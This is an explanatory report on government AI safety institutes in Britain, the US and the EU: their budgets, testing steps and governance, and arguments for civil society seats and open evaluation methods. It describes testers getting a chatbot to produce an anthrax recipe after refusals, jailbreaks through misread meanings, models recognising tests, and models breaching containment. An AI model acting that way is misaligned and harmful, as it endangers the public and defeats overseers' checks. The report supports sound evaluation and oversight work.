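# Civil society seats and open evaluation methods in government AI safety institutes

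## What is a government AI safety institute, and what does it do when it tests a model?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) and researches the risks they pose. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Around a dozen governments now have one, or something close to it, under various names. Most have no power to approve or block a model.

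The British institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development surprised even the company heads (New York Times report, carried by The Indian Express, May 2026). *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces the institute to a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023 and made permanent around the time of its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November.

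*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives the UK government's reasons for creating the institute. Most testing of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, to no common standard, and nobody outside could verify the results. Tests that touch on national security require sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. Ministers also thought they needed to understand the technology better before they could regulate it well. They gave the institute three functions: to evaluate models through structured tests of what a model can do, tends to do, or does to the people who use it; to conduct basic research on AI safety; and to help companies, governments, academics, civil society and the public exchange information. The institute is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe, and takes no responsibility for a company's decision to release a model.

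Araujo and colleagues found much the same pattern in the American and Japanese institutes of 2023 and 2024. Both were technical government bodies with a mandate for advanced AI and no regulatory powers. The European Union's AI Office is the clear exception because it enforces the Union's AI law as well as evaluating models.

### The main bodies, and what they cost

Britain's institute has been called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) since February 2025, when ministers also removed bias and freedom of speech from its focus. It is part of the science and technology ministry, DSIT. Computer Weekly reported that Andy Burnham's new government decided in July 2026 to disband DSIT in favour of a larger department.

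The American body has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the standards agency NIST. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*, CAISI was to sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It was also to assess foreign AI systems and to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, a task that is more trade policy than safety testing. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The change followed President Trump's order that federal agencies stop using the words "artificial intelligence", described in Tom's Hardware's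 *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Most documents about the centre still call it CAISI.

The two bodies differ greatly in size. The AI Security Institute puts its own budget at £66 million per financial year and its technical staff at more than 100. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. For CAISI the figures do not quite agree:

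- Members of Congress, in their *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), gave $10 million, as did the Associated Press in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).
- NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) has $11 million, with a request to raise it to $28 million in fiscal year 2027.
- IFP, a Washington think tank, has $15 million.

On any of these figures, the British institute has roughly six to nine times as much money each year as the American one. The New York Times compared £360 million for Britain with $10 million for America, but the British sum must cover several years, judging by the institute's own annual figure. The American institute had about a dozen staff when Araujo and colleagues wrote in October 2024, and the Associated Press has since reported departures and the lack of a permanent director. CAISI's legal basis is also weak. A House committee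 did not advance a bill to write it into law until June 2026, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported.

Both belong to a network that governments set up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India have similar institutes but are not members. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* records that in December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became coordinator. The network's main product so far is guidance on how to test. It completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, at a meeting in Seoul that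 the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises.

### One test, step by step

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model named Mythos but kept it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in the world's computer networks. UK AISI tested the model and released findings six days after the announcement. Such a test is partly a measurement, but at nearly every step somebody also has to make a choice that the measurement does not settle.

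Someone must first choose which risks to test for, and the results won't cover harms left out. This was easy with Mythos because Anthropic itself had named hacking as the worry, but the choice is usually harder. The British government's founding paper listed four areas for early tests: help for malicious actors, such as advice on weapons or cyberattacks; harms to society, such as manipulation, discrimination and loss of privacy; the strength of a system's safeguards; and loss of human control. No institute has the staff to cover all four equally. In a piece for the network, France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to ask which decision a test will inform, for whom, and what result would change it. This is sensible advice, but it leaves open whose decisions count.

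The institute then needs access to a model, and the company also has a choice in this because access is mostly voluntary. UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing. CAISI examines unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to the Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). British testers have worked on more than 30 advanced models, by DSIT's count, but the companies do not tell them how the models were trained.

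Evaluators then choose the tasks. They cannot test most serious harms directly, so they build stand-ins. One of UK AISI's stand-ins for hacking is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours. UK AISI also tests safeguards by trying to get a model to answer dangerous requests that it normally refuses. Singapore's institute has raised the question of whether to test the model alone or the whole system that people use, including its tools and filters. The choice matters because a model may be dangerous in only one of these settings.

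The result of a test depends heavily on how hard the testers push the model. Elicitation means the prompts, tools, computing budget and number of attempts they give it to bring out its best performance. In one session that the New York Times watched, a chatbot refused to list the ingredients for making anthrax, and it would have been recorded as safe if testing had stopped there. Four testers then used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually produced a recipe.

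A model is more likely to complete a task at least once if it gets more attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 5% chance of success on a single attempt therefore has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty. Testers must judge how many attempts are realistic, which depends on the attacker they have in mind. UK AISI made a related point in July 2026, saying that one should always read a cyber result together with the computing budget behind it because low-budget tests can understate the risk (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026).

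The evaluator also has to choose how to score the results. Suppose a model completes 31 of the 32 steps of the network attack. It scores zero if only finished attacks count, and 97% if each step earns credit. Either rule is defensible. The evaluator must then decide whether a fixed rule, another AI model, or a human expert does the marking. A program can check whether the attacker in a network attack reached the target, but someone has to judge whether a written recipe would work.

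To conclude from a completed exercise that a model is a danger to real companies, the evaluator needs an argument that the exercise resembles a real, defended network. A success shows that the model can do the task under the test conditions. Failures are harder to interpret, because the testers may not have pushed the model hard enough. UK AISI also studies whether models can recognise a test and change their behaviour, which would make a reassuring result even less reliable. Its founding paper acknowledged in 2023 that evaluations might not find the full limits of a model's capabilities or establish that its safeguards work.

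After testing a model, the institute usually tells the company directly about any weaknesses it found. Xander Davies, who leads the UK AISI team that attacks safeguards, told the New York Times that companies try to fix what his team finds and report back. His team had recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. A minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, told Parliament in February 2026 that developers had addressed "a large number" of such vulnerabilities before release (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That is probably true and would be the best evidence that the institutes do some good, but outsiders cannot check it without knowing what the vulnerabilities were and how well the fixes held.

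Institutes also report to government separately. In November 2026, UK AISI wrote to Prime Minister Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them, though it was highly uncertain about this. Burnham could have kept the letter private. The public learned of it because he cited it before a parliamentary committee and asked the institute to publish it (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

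The last choice is what to publish, and practice varies widely. UK AISI published its Mythos findings within a week but keeps much of its other research private, sharing it only with certain government agencies and companies. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that CAISI had stopped publishing its research altogether. Canada's institute has urged the network to be as open as possible about a test's aims and methods, while withholding details that would help an attacker or let the test material leak into the training of future models.

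### Two separate proposals

The proposals use three terms that need defining. An *evaluation method* is everything another person would need to repeat a test and judge it: the tasks, set-up, scoring, analysis, and rule for drawing a conclusion. An institute that publishes only a score and a paragraph of explanation has not published its method. *Civil society* means organised groups outside government and business, such as rights groups, consumer bodies, trade unions and community organisations. Academics are a separate group, with different expertise and often different interests. A *seat* is a standing place on a body that advises or governs an institute, and it may carry a vote or only the right to give advice. Attending an event, as civil society organisations did at the network's meeting in Seoul, does not count as having a seat.

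One proposal is for governments to give civil society seats on the bodies that advise or govern the institutes. The other is for the institutes to publish enough of their evaluation methods for outsiders to check the tests.

People who want civil society seats in an institute often want open evaluation methods too, but an institute could adopt either alone. It could publish every task and scoring script while ministers and companies still chose which risks to test. It could also give a trade union and a consumer group full votes, but bind them to secrecy and publish nothing. A seat gives its holder some say over which risks the institute tests and whom it tells. Open methods let anyone outside the institute find badly built tasks, weak elicitation, or scoring rules that make a model look better than it is. The two proposals overlap when the institute decides what to publish, because a board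 with enough authority could order it to release or withhold its methods.

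## Who has a say in these institutes today?

An institute can involve outsiders to very different degrees. It may inform them by publishing a report or holding a briefing. It may consult them by asking for their views on a particular occasion, without committing to follow them. A standing advisory seat involves them more, since they hear about plans early and can return to a question at the next meeting. At most, an institute can give them a vote on its decisions, such as which risks to test for and what to publish.

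Only ministers and officials have a vote in the British, US and EU institutes. Civil society has its strongest position in the EU, where the law gives it advisory seats. In the US, some non-profits belong to a research consortium linked to the institute. In Britain, it is hard to find any permanent role for civil society.

Members of an advisory body may vote to elect a chair or adopt an opinion, but the body still only gives advice. That advice carries more weight if the institute has to respond to it, because officials can more easily ignore advice they don't have to answer. Who picks the members also matters, since a ministry that chooses its own advisers can choose people who will agree with it.

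### Britain: a division of a ministry

The AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate of DSIT, so its directors answer to the department's senior officials, who answer to ministers. The directors in late 2026 are Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the November warning, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

The centre of government also takes a direct interest in who leads the institute. Burnham and his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced its new vice-chair in the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Leung, formerly the institute's chief technology officer, became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce at the same time.

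This arrangement lets ministers redirect the work easily. They did not need any outside body's consent when they removed bias and freedom of speech from the institute's focus in February 2025.

The institute did begin life with outside advisers of a kind. The taskforce that came before it had an External Advisory Board, and the government kept the board on at the launch. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described the members as "industry heavyweights from national security to computer science". Six months later the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, named three of them in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024):

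- Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist
- Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency
- Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser

Two of the three were serving government officials, so "external" meant outside the institute more than outside the state. None of the three came from a rights group, a consumer body or a trade union. Hogarth said there were other members, whom he described as national security, technical "and other specialists". That description could cover almost anyone, so it is unclear whether civil society ever had a seat on the board. It is also unclear whether the board still meets. Neither document mentions any duty to respond to the board's advice, or any power for the board beyond giving it.

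The institute's other contacts with civil society have been occasional and consultative. Some civil society leaders joined ministers and company heads for talks on the last day of the Bletchley Park summit. The institute also ran the secretariat for an international scientific report on AI safety, chaired by Bengio, and in 2024 it promised that the final version would draw on evidence from civil society as well as academia.

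Recruitment also gives some groups influence, though less visibly. According to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, the institute draws its staff from the intelligence agencies, academia and technology companies. These are sensible places to find people who can break into an AI system. But somebody who spent ten years at GCHQ will probably think first of the harms that GCHQ worries about, and as far as anyone can tell, no outsider has a permanent role at the institute in which to raise the others.

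### The United States: a consortium for those with technical skills

CAISI is likewise part of a larger government body, NIST. Unlike the British institute, it has a large membership organisation around it, the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which NIST set up to bring companies, universities, public agencies and civil society groups into its work on measuring AI. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, the consortium started with about 200 members and grew to about 280.

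Some of the early members were non-profits. NIST collected statements from members, including METR, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, and the Center for AI Safety, which researches ways to measure and improve safety. Both are specialist AI organisations. Benefits Data Trust, which focused on people's access to social programmes, was closer to the sort of group campaigners mean when they ask for civil society to have a voice.

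To join, an organisation sends NIST a letter of interest showing that it has relevant technical capabilities. NIST accepts complete applications on a first-come, first-served basis. The new member then signs a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement, a contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside partner pool staff, equipment or know-how for joint research. Civic Hacker, a small software company that joined early, said it was contributing personnel, software, prototypes and memos.

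These rules suit a body that exists to divide up research work, but they serve representation rather poorly. A tenants' association may know a lot about how landlords use automated screening but have nobody who could write a test for it. NIST accepts qualified applicants in the order they apply, so no rule keeps companies from outnumbering everyone else.

In May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and changed its purpose. The consortium keeps some of its earlier work but now concentrates on AI measurement, innovation and adoption, and its aims include promoting the use of American AI technology. Existing members did not have to reapply, though they had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. NIST divided the work among six task groups:

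- One drafts early versions of testing standards, which NIST will pass to the standards process that the private sector leads.
- One builds a toolkit for assessing the risks and impacts of AI, for use in a NIST programme called ARIA.
- One looks for gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation.
- One works with IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, on faults such as misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and flawed reasoning, so that intelligence analysts can rely on language models.
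- One writes templates for documenting datasets, models, systems and tests.
- One, restarted from the old consortium, shares methods for measuring chemical and biological risks.

The group on gaps in evaluation science comes closest to giving civil society a say over test methods. NIST says it will take input from a range of organisation types, sectors and stakeholder roles, so a non-profit member could argue there that existing tests miss something important. Members can give technical advice on a standing basis, which ranks above consultation on the scale. Their role does not extend to choosing which models CAISI tests, which risks it tests for, or what it publishes.

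FedScoop reported that NIST had not shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the members shaped important guidance or the consortium was mostly a mailing list.

### What outsiders asked for in September 2024

In a well-documented case of plain consultation, the American institute's leaders and staff also attended a listening session on 13 September 2024 at the Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton, ahead of the international network's first meeting that November. The Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024) summarises the discussion without attributing remarks to individuals, as the meeting's rules required.

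Fifteen organisations took part, six of them universities. Others included the RAND research institute, the Mozilla Foundation, the Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns for digital rights, and the National Fair Housing Alliance, which fights housing discrimination. Two were African universities or institutes, one in Senegal and one in South Africa. None of the fifteen was a trade union.

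Many of the participants' requests were for clarity about how the institute would carry out its mission, what powers the international network would have, and what the network would not cover. They also wanted the institute to address a wider range of harms. They accepted that risks to national security and cybersecurity could have far-reaching consequences, but wanted attention to harms from AI already in use, such as bias in language models and failures of AI systems in critical infrastructure like the water supply.

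Participants worried that evaluators would aim for arbitrary thresholds while knowing little about how a company had built and trained its model. One argued that safety depends on how a model interacts with people and its surroundings, so it is not a property of the model itself. Evaluators should therefore test both a model's capabilities and its effects where people use it.

They asked for anthropologists, linguists and other social scientists to help design the tests. The readout gives a democratic reason for this and a technical one: in some languages, misread meanings could leave a model open to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round its safeguards. An English-speaking team of engineers might well miss such a weakness. The readout gives no worked example, so the claim is plausible but would need testing.

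Participants also thought the public would struggle to hold the institute to account if it published only outcomes. They wanted to know how a model had reached a result, and whether developers had used the findings when they built the next version. Another proposal was a shared system for reporting harms, with standard templates and a database that independent researchers could analyse. Governments might offer civil society groups incentives to contribute.

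The readout calls the involvement of civil society "critical", but it records no request for a seat on a governing or advisory board. In this setting, even people who wanted more influence asked for better consultation. The recommendation closest to a board seat was that the institute combine informal outreach with formal requests for comment, as NIST had done when it wrote its general framework for managing AI risk.

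The institute did not have to reply to the participants. Nine months later, the Commerce Department gave it a remit that emphasized "demonstrable risks" and was close to the opposite of what the participants had recommended. The change of administration explains this much better than any fault in the meeting, but a single meeting left nothing that a new administration would have had to abolish or argue against.

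### The European Union: advisory seats in law

The EU has two advisory bodies for its AI Act. The Advisory Forum represents interested groups, including civil society, and the Scientific Panel consists of individual experts. Both advise the European Commission, the EU's executive, which contains the AI Office. The Commission appointed the members of both on 1 June 2026, as it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

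The forum's legal basis is *Article 67*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act. Its membership must balance industry, start-ups, smaller firms, civil society and academia, as well as commercial and non-commercial interests. The Commission chooses members for two-year terms. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and for cybersecurity have permanent seats, along with three European standards bodies. The forum must meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report.

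The advisory forum has less control over its agenda. Under Article 67, it may prepare opinions and recommendations at the request of the Commission or of the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The article gives the forum no express right to issue unsolicited opinions and does not require the Commission to answer the opinions it does give. But the Commission must consult the forum, among others, when it requests technical standards under the Act or drafts common specifications, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026).

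The European Commission received more than 700 applications for the AI Act Advisory Forum and chose 174 members. ECNL, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, counted 36 members (21%) who represent organisations registered as non-profits. In *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), ECNL complains that only a fifth of the seats go to groups concerned with rights and the public interest, despite the requirement for balance. ECNL has a stake in this because one of its staff sits on the forum.

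The complaint describes the membership fairly, but the number does not prove that the Commission broke the law. Article 67 requires balance between commercial and non-commercial interests, and university members presumably count as non-commercial. Settling the point would require a full breakdown of the 174. The companies that make the most advanced models also have seats. Lupa.cz's *Česko bude mít hlas v poradním orgánu Unie k AI Actu* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the members.

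The forum also started late. The call for members closed in September 2025, and the Commission took nine months to appoint anyone. In April 2026, 30 organisations and five individuals objected in a letter to the head of the AI Office. They included Amnesty International, the European consumer organisation BEUC and a federation of public service unions. Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* (2026) argued that without the forum, discussion of the Act's prohibitions and its rules for high-risk systems took place mainly between the AI Office and the AI Board. Groups mostly needed contacts in Brussels to get a hearing.

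During the delay, the EU was debating the AI Omnibus, a package of changes to the Act, and the Advisory Forum could not use its legal right to advise because the Commission had not filled its seats. EDRi's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* says that discussion of the package's effects was limited to "Reality Checks" with a small group made up mostly of industry representatives. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, campaigns on this question, but the dates are not in dispute.

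The forum held its first meeting on 19 June 2026 and its second on 16 November. According to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, members adopted rules of procedure in November and elected two co-chairs for two-year terms. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe represents non-commercial members, and Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company, represents commercial ones. The Center had criticized the forum by signing the April letter of protest.

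The announcement does not include the forum's rules for voting on opinions. If a simple majority is enough, the other members can outvote the 36 non-profits on anything. The announcement also mentions no finished opinion. Five months after the forum's first meeting, the AI Office was still presenting subjects on which it might want advice, and members split into groups to discuss either AI companions or AI agents.

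### The European Union: experts on test methods

The Scientific Panel is the first source of advice on how to test general-purpose models, the kind behind the main chatbots. *Article 68*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, tasks the panel with contributing to "tools and methodologies for evaluating capabilities" of these models. The advisory forum has a general brief and could be asked about the same subject, but Article 67 does not specifically assign it that task.

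The European Commission chose the panel's 60 members for their expertise. They must be independent of AI providers, which rules out a provider's employees and any contractors whose work for it could compromise their independence. The Commission says that most members work in academia, while others come from the public sector, independent research or civil society. Bengio is a member and has also advised the British institute.

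Panel members serve in a personal capacity and may not take instructions from anyone, so a member who works for a civil society group does not represent it. The selection criteria allow for expertise in fundamental rights and equality, so members need not all be engineers. But no organisation has a right to a seat, whether it is a trade union or a company such as OpenAI.

The panel's powers, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), are considerably stronger than the forum's. The most important is the power to issue a "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model may pose a serious risk across the Union. Members can prepare an alert on their own initiative, and if a simple majority (31 of the 60) agrees, the panel sends it to the AI Office. The office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to process it. It must decide whether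 to use its enforcement powers, for instance by demanding documents from the company or evaluating the model. It may close the alert without acting, and the regulation does not expressly require it to explain why.

The panel can also seek information that companies have not made public. If at least a third of the panel agrees, the member in charge of a task may ask the AI Office to obtain it. If the office refuses, it must give the panel its reasons, and it must report regularly to the AI Board on such requests. The Commission can appoint a panel member to evaluate a model on its behalf. These experts are still advisers, since the Commission makes the final decision.

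The panel may consult outside groups, including civil society groups, by inviting them to a hearing to gather evidence if at least three panel members ask for one. The regulation requires the Commission to publish the list of participants and the hearing's conclusions.

The two bodies' first months reflect this difference. The panel had already influenced an investigation when the forum was choosing its first topic. In October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about AI models escaping human control. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's formal requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to say how often their models had breached containment and whether the EU was affected. At its November meeting the panel began to plan work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation,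 weapons and loss of control.

The leaders of both bodies at least talk to each other. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that they met at the forum two days before addressing a meeting of the AI Board in November. The Act does not require the panel to consult the forum, so whether civil society's views reach the people who advise on test methods will depend largely on informal contacts like these.

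### Other countries, and influence without a seat

It is unclear whether the institutes in Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India and Australia give civil society any formal role. Their agreements with one another are between governments. When Britain and Australia signed one in May 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* described shared research, joint work on good practice in testing, and staff exchanges between the two institutes, but mentioned no role for outside groups. Canada's National Research Council, a government body, has observer status on the EU's forum, so it has a place in Europe's consultations regardless of what Canada does at home.

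Some of the organisations with the most influence over these institutes hold no seat in them. Companies give UK AISI access to their models voluntarily, so a company can prevent a test on its own by withholding a model. In September 2026, the institute wrote that Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the US had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. According to reports that month, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them.

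By October the position had improved. Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He also conceded that a country relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". No advisory board in London could overrule a refusal from Anthropic or the White House. The EU is better placed because it can demand information from companies by law.

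The table sets out the formal arrangements for outsiders in Britain, the US and the EU.

| Body | Who sits | Who chooses them | Vote or advice | Duty to reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK External Advisory Board (current status unclear) | In 2024, Bengio, two security officials and others not named | The institute and its predecessor taskforce | Advice | None announced |
| NIST AI Consortium | More than 280 companies, universities, public bodies and non-profits | NIST, in order of application, from those with technical capabilities | Technical advice and joint research | None announced |
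| US listening session, September 2024 | 15 academic, research and civil society organisations, on one occasion | Not published | Consultation only | None |
| EU Advisory Forum | 174 members, 36 of them from registered non-profits, with permanent places for five EU and standards bodies | The Commission | Advice, though members vote on their own rules and co-chairs | None in Article 67 |
| EU Scientific Panel | 60 independent experts in a personal capacity | The Commission | Advice, though a majority vote can issue a formal alert | A decision on each alert, and reasons for refusing a request for information |

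## Should civil society have seats, and what could go wrong?

Complaints about who gets a say in AI safety predate the institutes. On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley Park summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners published an open letter to Rishi Sunak. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the Open Rights Group and the campaign Connected by Data coordinated it, and the signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and trade union confederations from Europe and the United States. Cantwell-Corn (2023) reported in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* that the signatories thought the agenda focused too much on remote threats from advanced models and too little on workers fired by algorithms or borrowers profiled by postcode. They wanted the communities most exposed to these harms to have an "equal seat at the table".

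Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, said the small venue allowed only 100 guests, according to Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit*. That limit explains the number of guests, but not how the organisers divided the places. Amba Kak, who runs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, was one of three civil society representatives at the summit table, according to the institute's *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing*. Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* reported that one in ten participants, many of them from civil society, found the discussion inadequate.

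Twelve organisations and individuals who attended the summit issued a joint statement, CDT's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023). They asked that any new institute be independent of industry and study AI where people use it. They also conceded that they were "a limited few" who could not speak for everyone AI affects.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU promised to "actively include" a wide range of voices, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists 18 companies and industry bodies among the participants, along with nine academic and civil society bodies, four of them universities or research institutes, but no trade unions.

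Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that researches the effects of data and AI on society, thought the summit had not fixed the problem. In Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review*, he made the same complaint about the new institutes, where he said civil society had little "presence at board level" to help set priorities. This is the most direct call for seats. Minbyun's *Statement of Korean Civil Society on the 2024 AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from six Korean organisations, instead called for binding laws and international rules that companies could not evade. The Bletchley attendees also put regulation first. A government that offered these groups seats instead of regulation would be giving them something they had asked for less urgently, or not at all.

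### The people who bear a risk

The democratic argument for seats is that people who will bear the consequences of a public decision have a right to some control over it. No institute can test for everything, so somebody has to choose which risks to test. At present, ministers and officials choose, and companies influence the choice by offering or withholding models. On this argument, the people who bear the risks should also have a standing role in the choice.

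The signatories of the Bletchley letter made roughly this case. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) gives it a basis in political philosophy. One of the paper's six tests of legitimate authority is non-domination, the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that nobody should hold an uncontrolled power to interfere arbitrarily in other people's lives. An arrangement passes only if it gives the people it affects a practical way to challenge, review and override decisions. On a scale of strong, adequate, strained and failing, Rost rated UK AISI "strained" for both non-domination and legitimacy, partly because ministers had removed bias and wider social harms from its scope.

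Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one analyst's judgement. He gave the EU's AI Act the same two ratings, although an elected parliament passed it and it provides for advisory seats. The Commission had not yet filled those seats, so his ratings cannot show whether seats help. His complaint about non-domination in Britain is also mainly about the companies, which can stop cooperating whenever they like. An institute that cannot block a model has little power to interfere in anyone's life. Its choices still matter, because ministers are unlikely to act on a harm that nobody has measured. But the argument would be stronger if the institute were a regulator.

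Elected ministers can also reply that they already represent the people who bear the risks. Voters can remove a minister but not a think tank. This seems a good reason not to give civil society a majority or a veto. It is a weaker reason to refuse a few seats, because no general election will be decided by the testing plan of an institute with about a hundred technical staff.

The democratic argument is also stronger for risks that fall on particular groups. Hiring software that screens out disabled applicants harms identifiable people, so they have a special claim to decide how to test for it. Everyone would bear the risk of an engineered pandemic, so no particular group has such a claim. The argument is therefore strongest for the kinds of harm that British ministers have dropped and weakest for the ones that UK AISI still tests for.

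Even if people at risk deserve a say, no organisation speaks for "the public". *AI Governance* (2025), a report by the French think tank Renaissance Numérique based on meetings with more than 60 experts, looked at 130 non-commercial organisations in a Stanford University database of groups working on "safe" or "responsible" AI. Few represented people in Africa, Asia or Latin America. The think tank also identified 21 organisations that, in its view, use money from Silicon Valley billionaires to promote concern about the far future at the expense of attention to present harms such as discrimination and monopoly. Those organisations would presumably answer that preventing a catastrophe is just as much in the public interest. A ministry that gave seats to only one camp would be taking sides in this dispute.

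But a member can be useful without speaking for everyone. The TUC speaks for 48 unions with 5.5 million members, who can complain if it misrepresents them. A research institute without members can still present its own evidence. Ministers could state what each seat is for and choose its holder to match, for example a union to represent workers and a consumer body to represent customers. Together these members would still not represent the whole public, but outsiders could at least check each member's claim to represent someone.

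### Harms that laboratory staff miss

Some supporters of seats care more about improving the tests than about rights. A test can only find harms that its designers thought to look for, and people who live with AI systems run into harms that the designers did not anticipate. If those people had seats, the institute would test for more of these harms.

*Under the radar?* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2024) reviews the literature on testing and draws on interviews with 16 experts from AI developers, testing companies, university laboratories and civil society. The problems it lists include the small part that affected communities play in designing and running tests, and a lack of diversity in red teams, the groups that attack a system to find its flaws. It suggests that governments could require more public participation in creating tests. The interviews are decent evidence that these problems exist,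 but they do not measure how many harms testers miss as a result.

Renaissance Numérique cites the Dutch tax authority's fraud detection system, which turned out to discriminate, though its designers presumably didn't intend it to. It also cites a study that Amnesty International and AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates algorithms, published in November 2023 on how TikTok's recommendations might affect teenagers' health. Three months later the European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok. The timing suggests that the study had some influence but does not prove it.

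Amnesty and AI Forensics did this work without a seat on any official body, so their example supports funding independent investigations as much as it supports putting campaigners on boards. A seat would add a reliable way to turn the discovery of a harm into a test for it, ideally before the next model goes on sale. But people have no everyday experience of some risks, such as a chatbot helping a terrorist grow a pathogen.

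One objection is that members without technical training cannot judge tests, and for many decisions this is true. Someone who has never attacked a network cannot say whether a cyber exercise resembles a well-defended network, or whether twenty attempts are enough. Lay members voting on such questions would guess or follow the most persuasive expert.

But expertise does not settle every decision. Suppose an institute can spend the next six months testing AI models for either their ability to help defraud pensioners or their ability to help attack corporate networks. Its engineers can say what each set of tests would cost and how reliable the results would be, but they have no special knowledge of whether pensioners or companies deserve protection first. Lay members would need enough training to follow the engineers' advice, but much less than they would need to write the tests.

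Participants at the American institute's 2024 listening session questioned who counts as an expert. According to the Institute for Advanced Study, they thought evaluators might include people who work on surveillance or on the extraction of land, energy and data. Some also suggested that officials stop asking civil society for lists of harms and instead examine how AI shifts power between groups. How AI shifts power is a worthwhile research question, but an institute would struggle to design a model test for it.

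### A counterweight to the companies

Companies supply the models that institutes test, employ many of the people institutes want to hire, and fund much of the research that trains the rest. A public body that depends this heavily on an industry tends to adopt the industry's view of what matters. Institutes should therefore include members with no stake in the industry, who would resist that tendency.

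Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro (2025) argue in *Civil Society* that governments find it hard to compete for talent and so depend on consultants or the AI companies at every step of making AI policy. Adam Cantwell-Corn of Connected by Data told Computer Weekly that companies also have a less visible influence, because they shape university research through funding and through computing power that only they have. A recruit may therefore arrive at an institute with the industry's outlook without ever having worked in the industry.

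The main evidence that this affects testing comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute. Many evaluators its researchers spoke to for *Safety first?* (2024) thought current practice served companies better than the public or regulators. They said large technology companies have more incentive to test how well a model performs and whether it might embarrass them than to test for harms that would matter more to society. *Under the radar?* similarly concluded that existing tests seemed to meet "corporate needs or academic curiosity".

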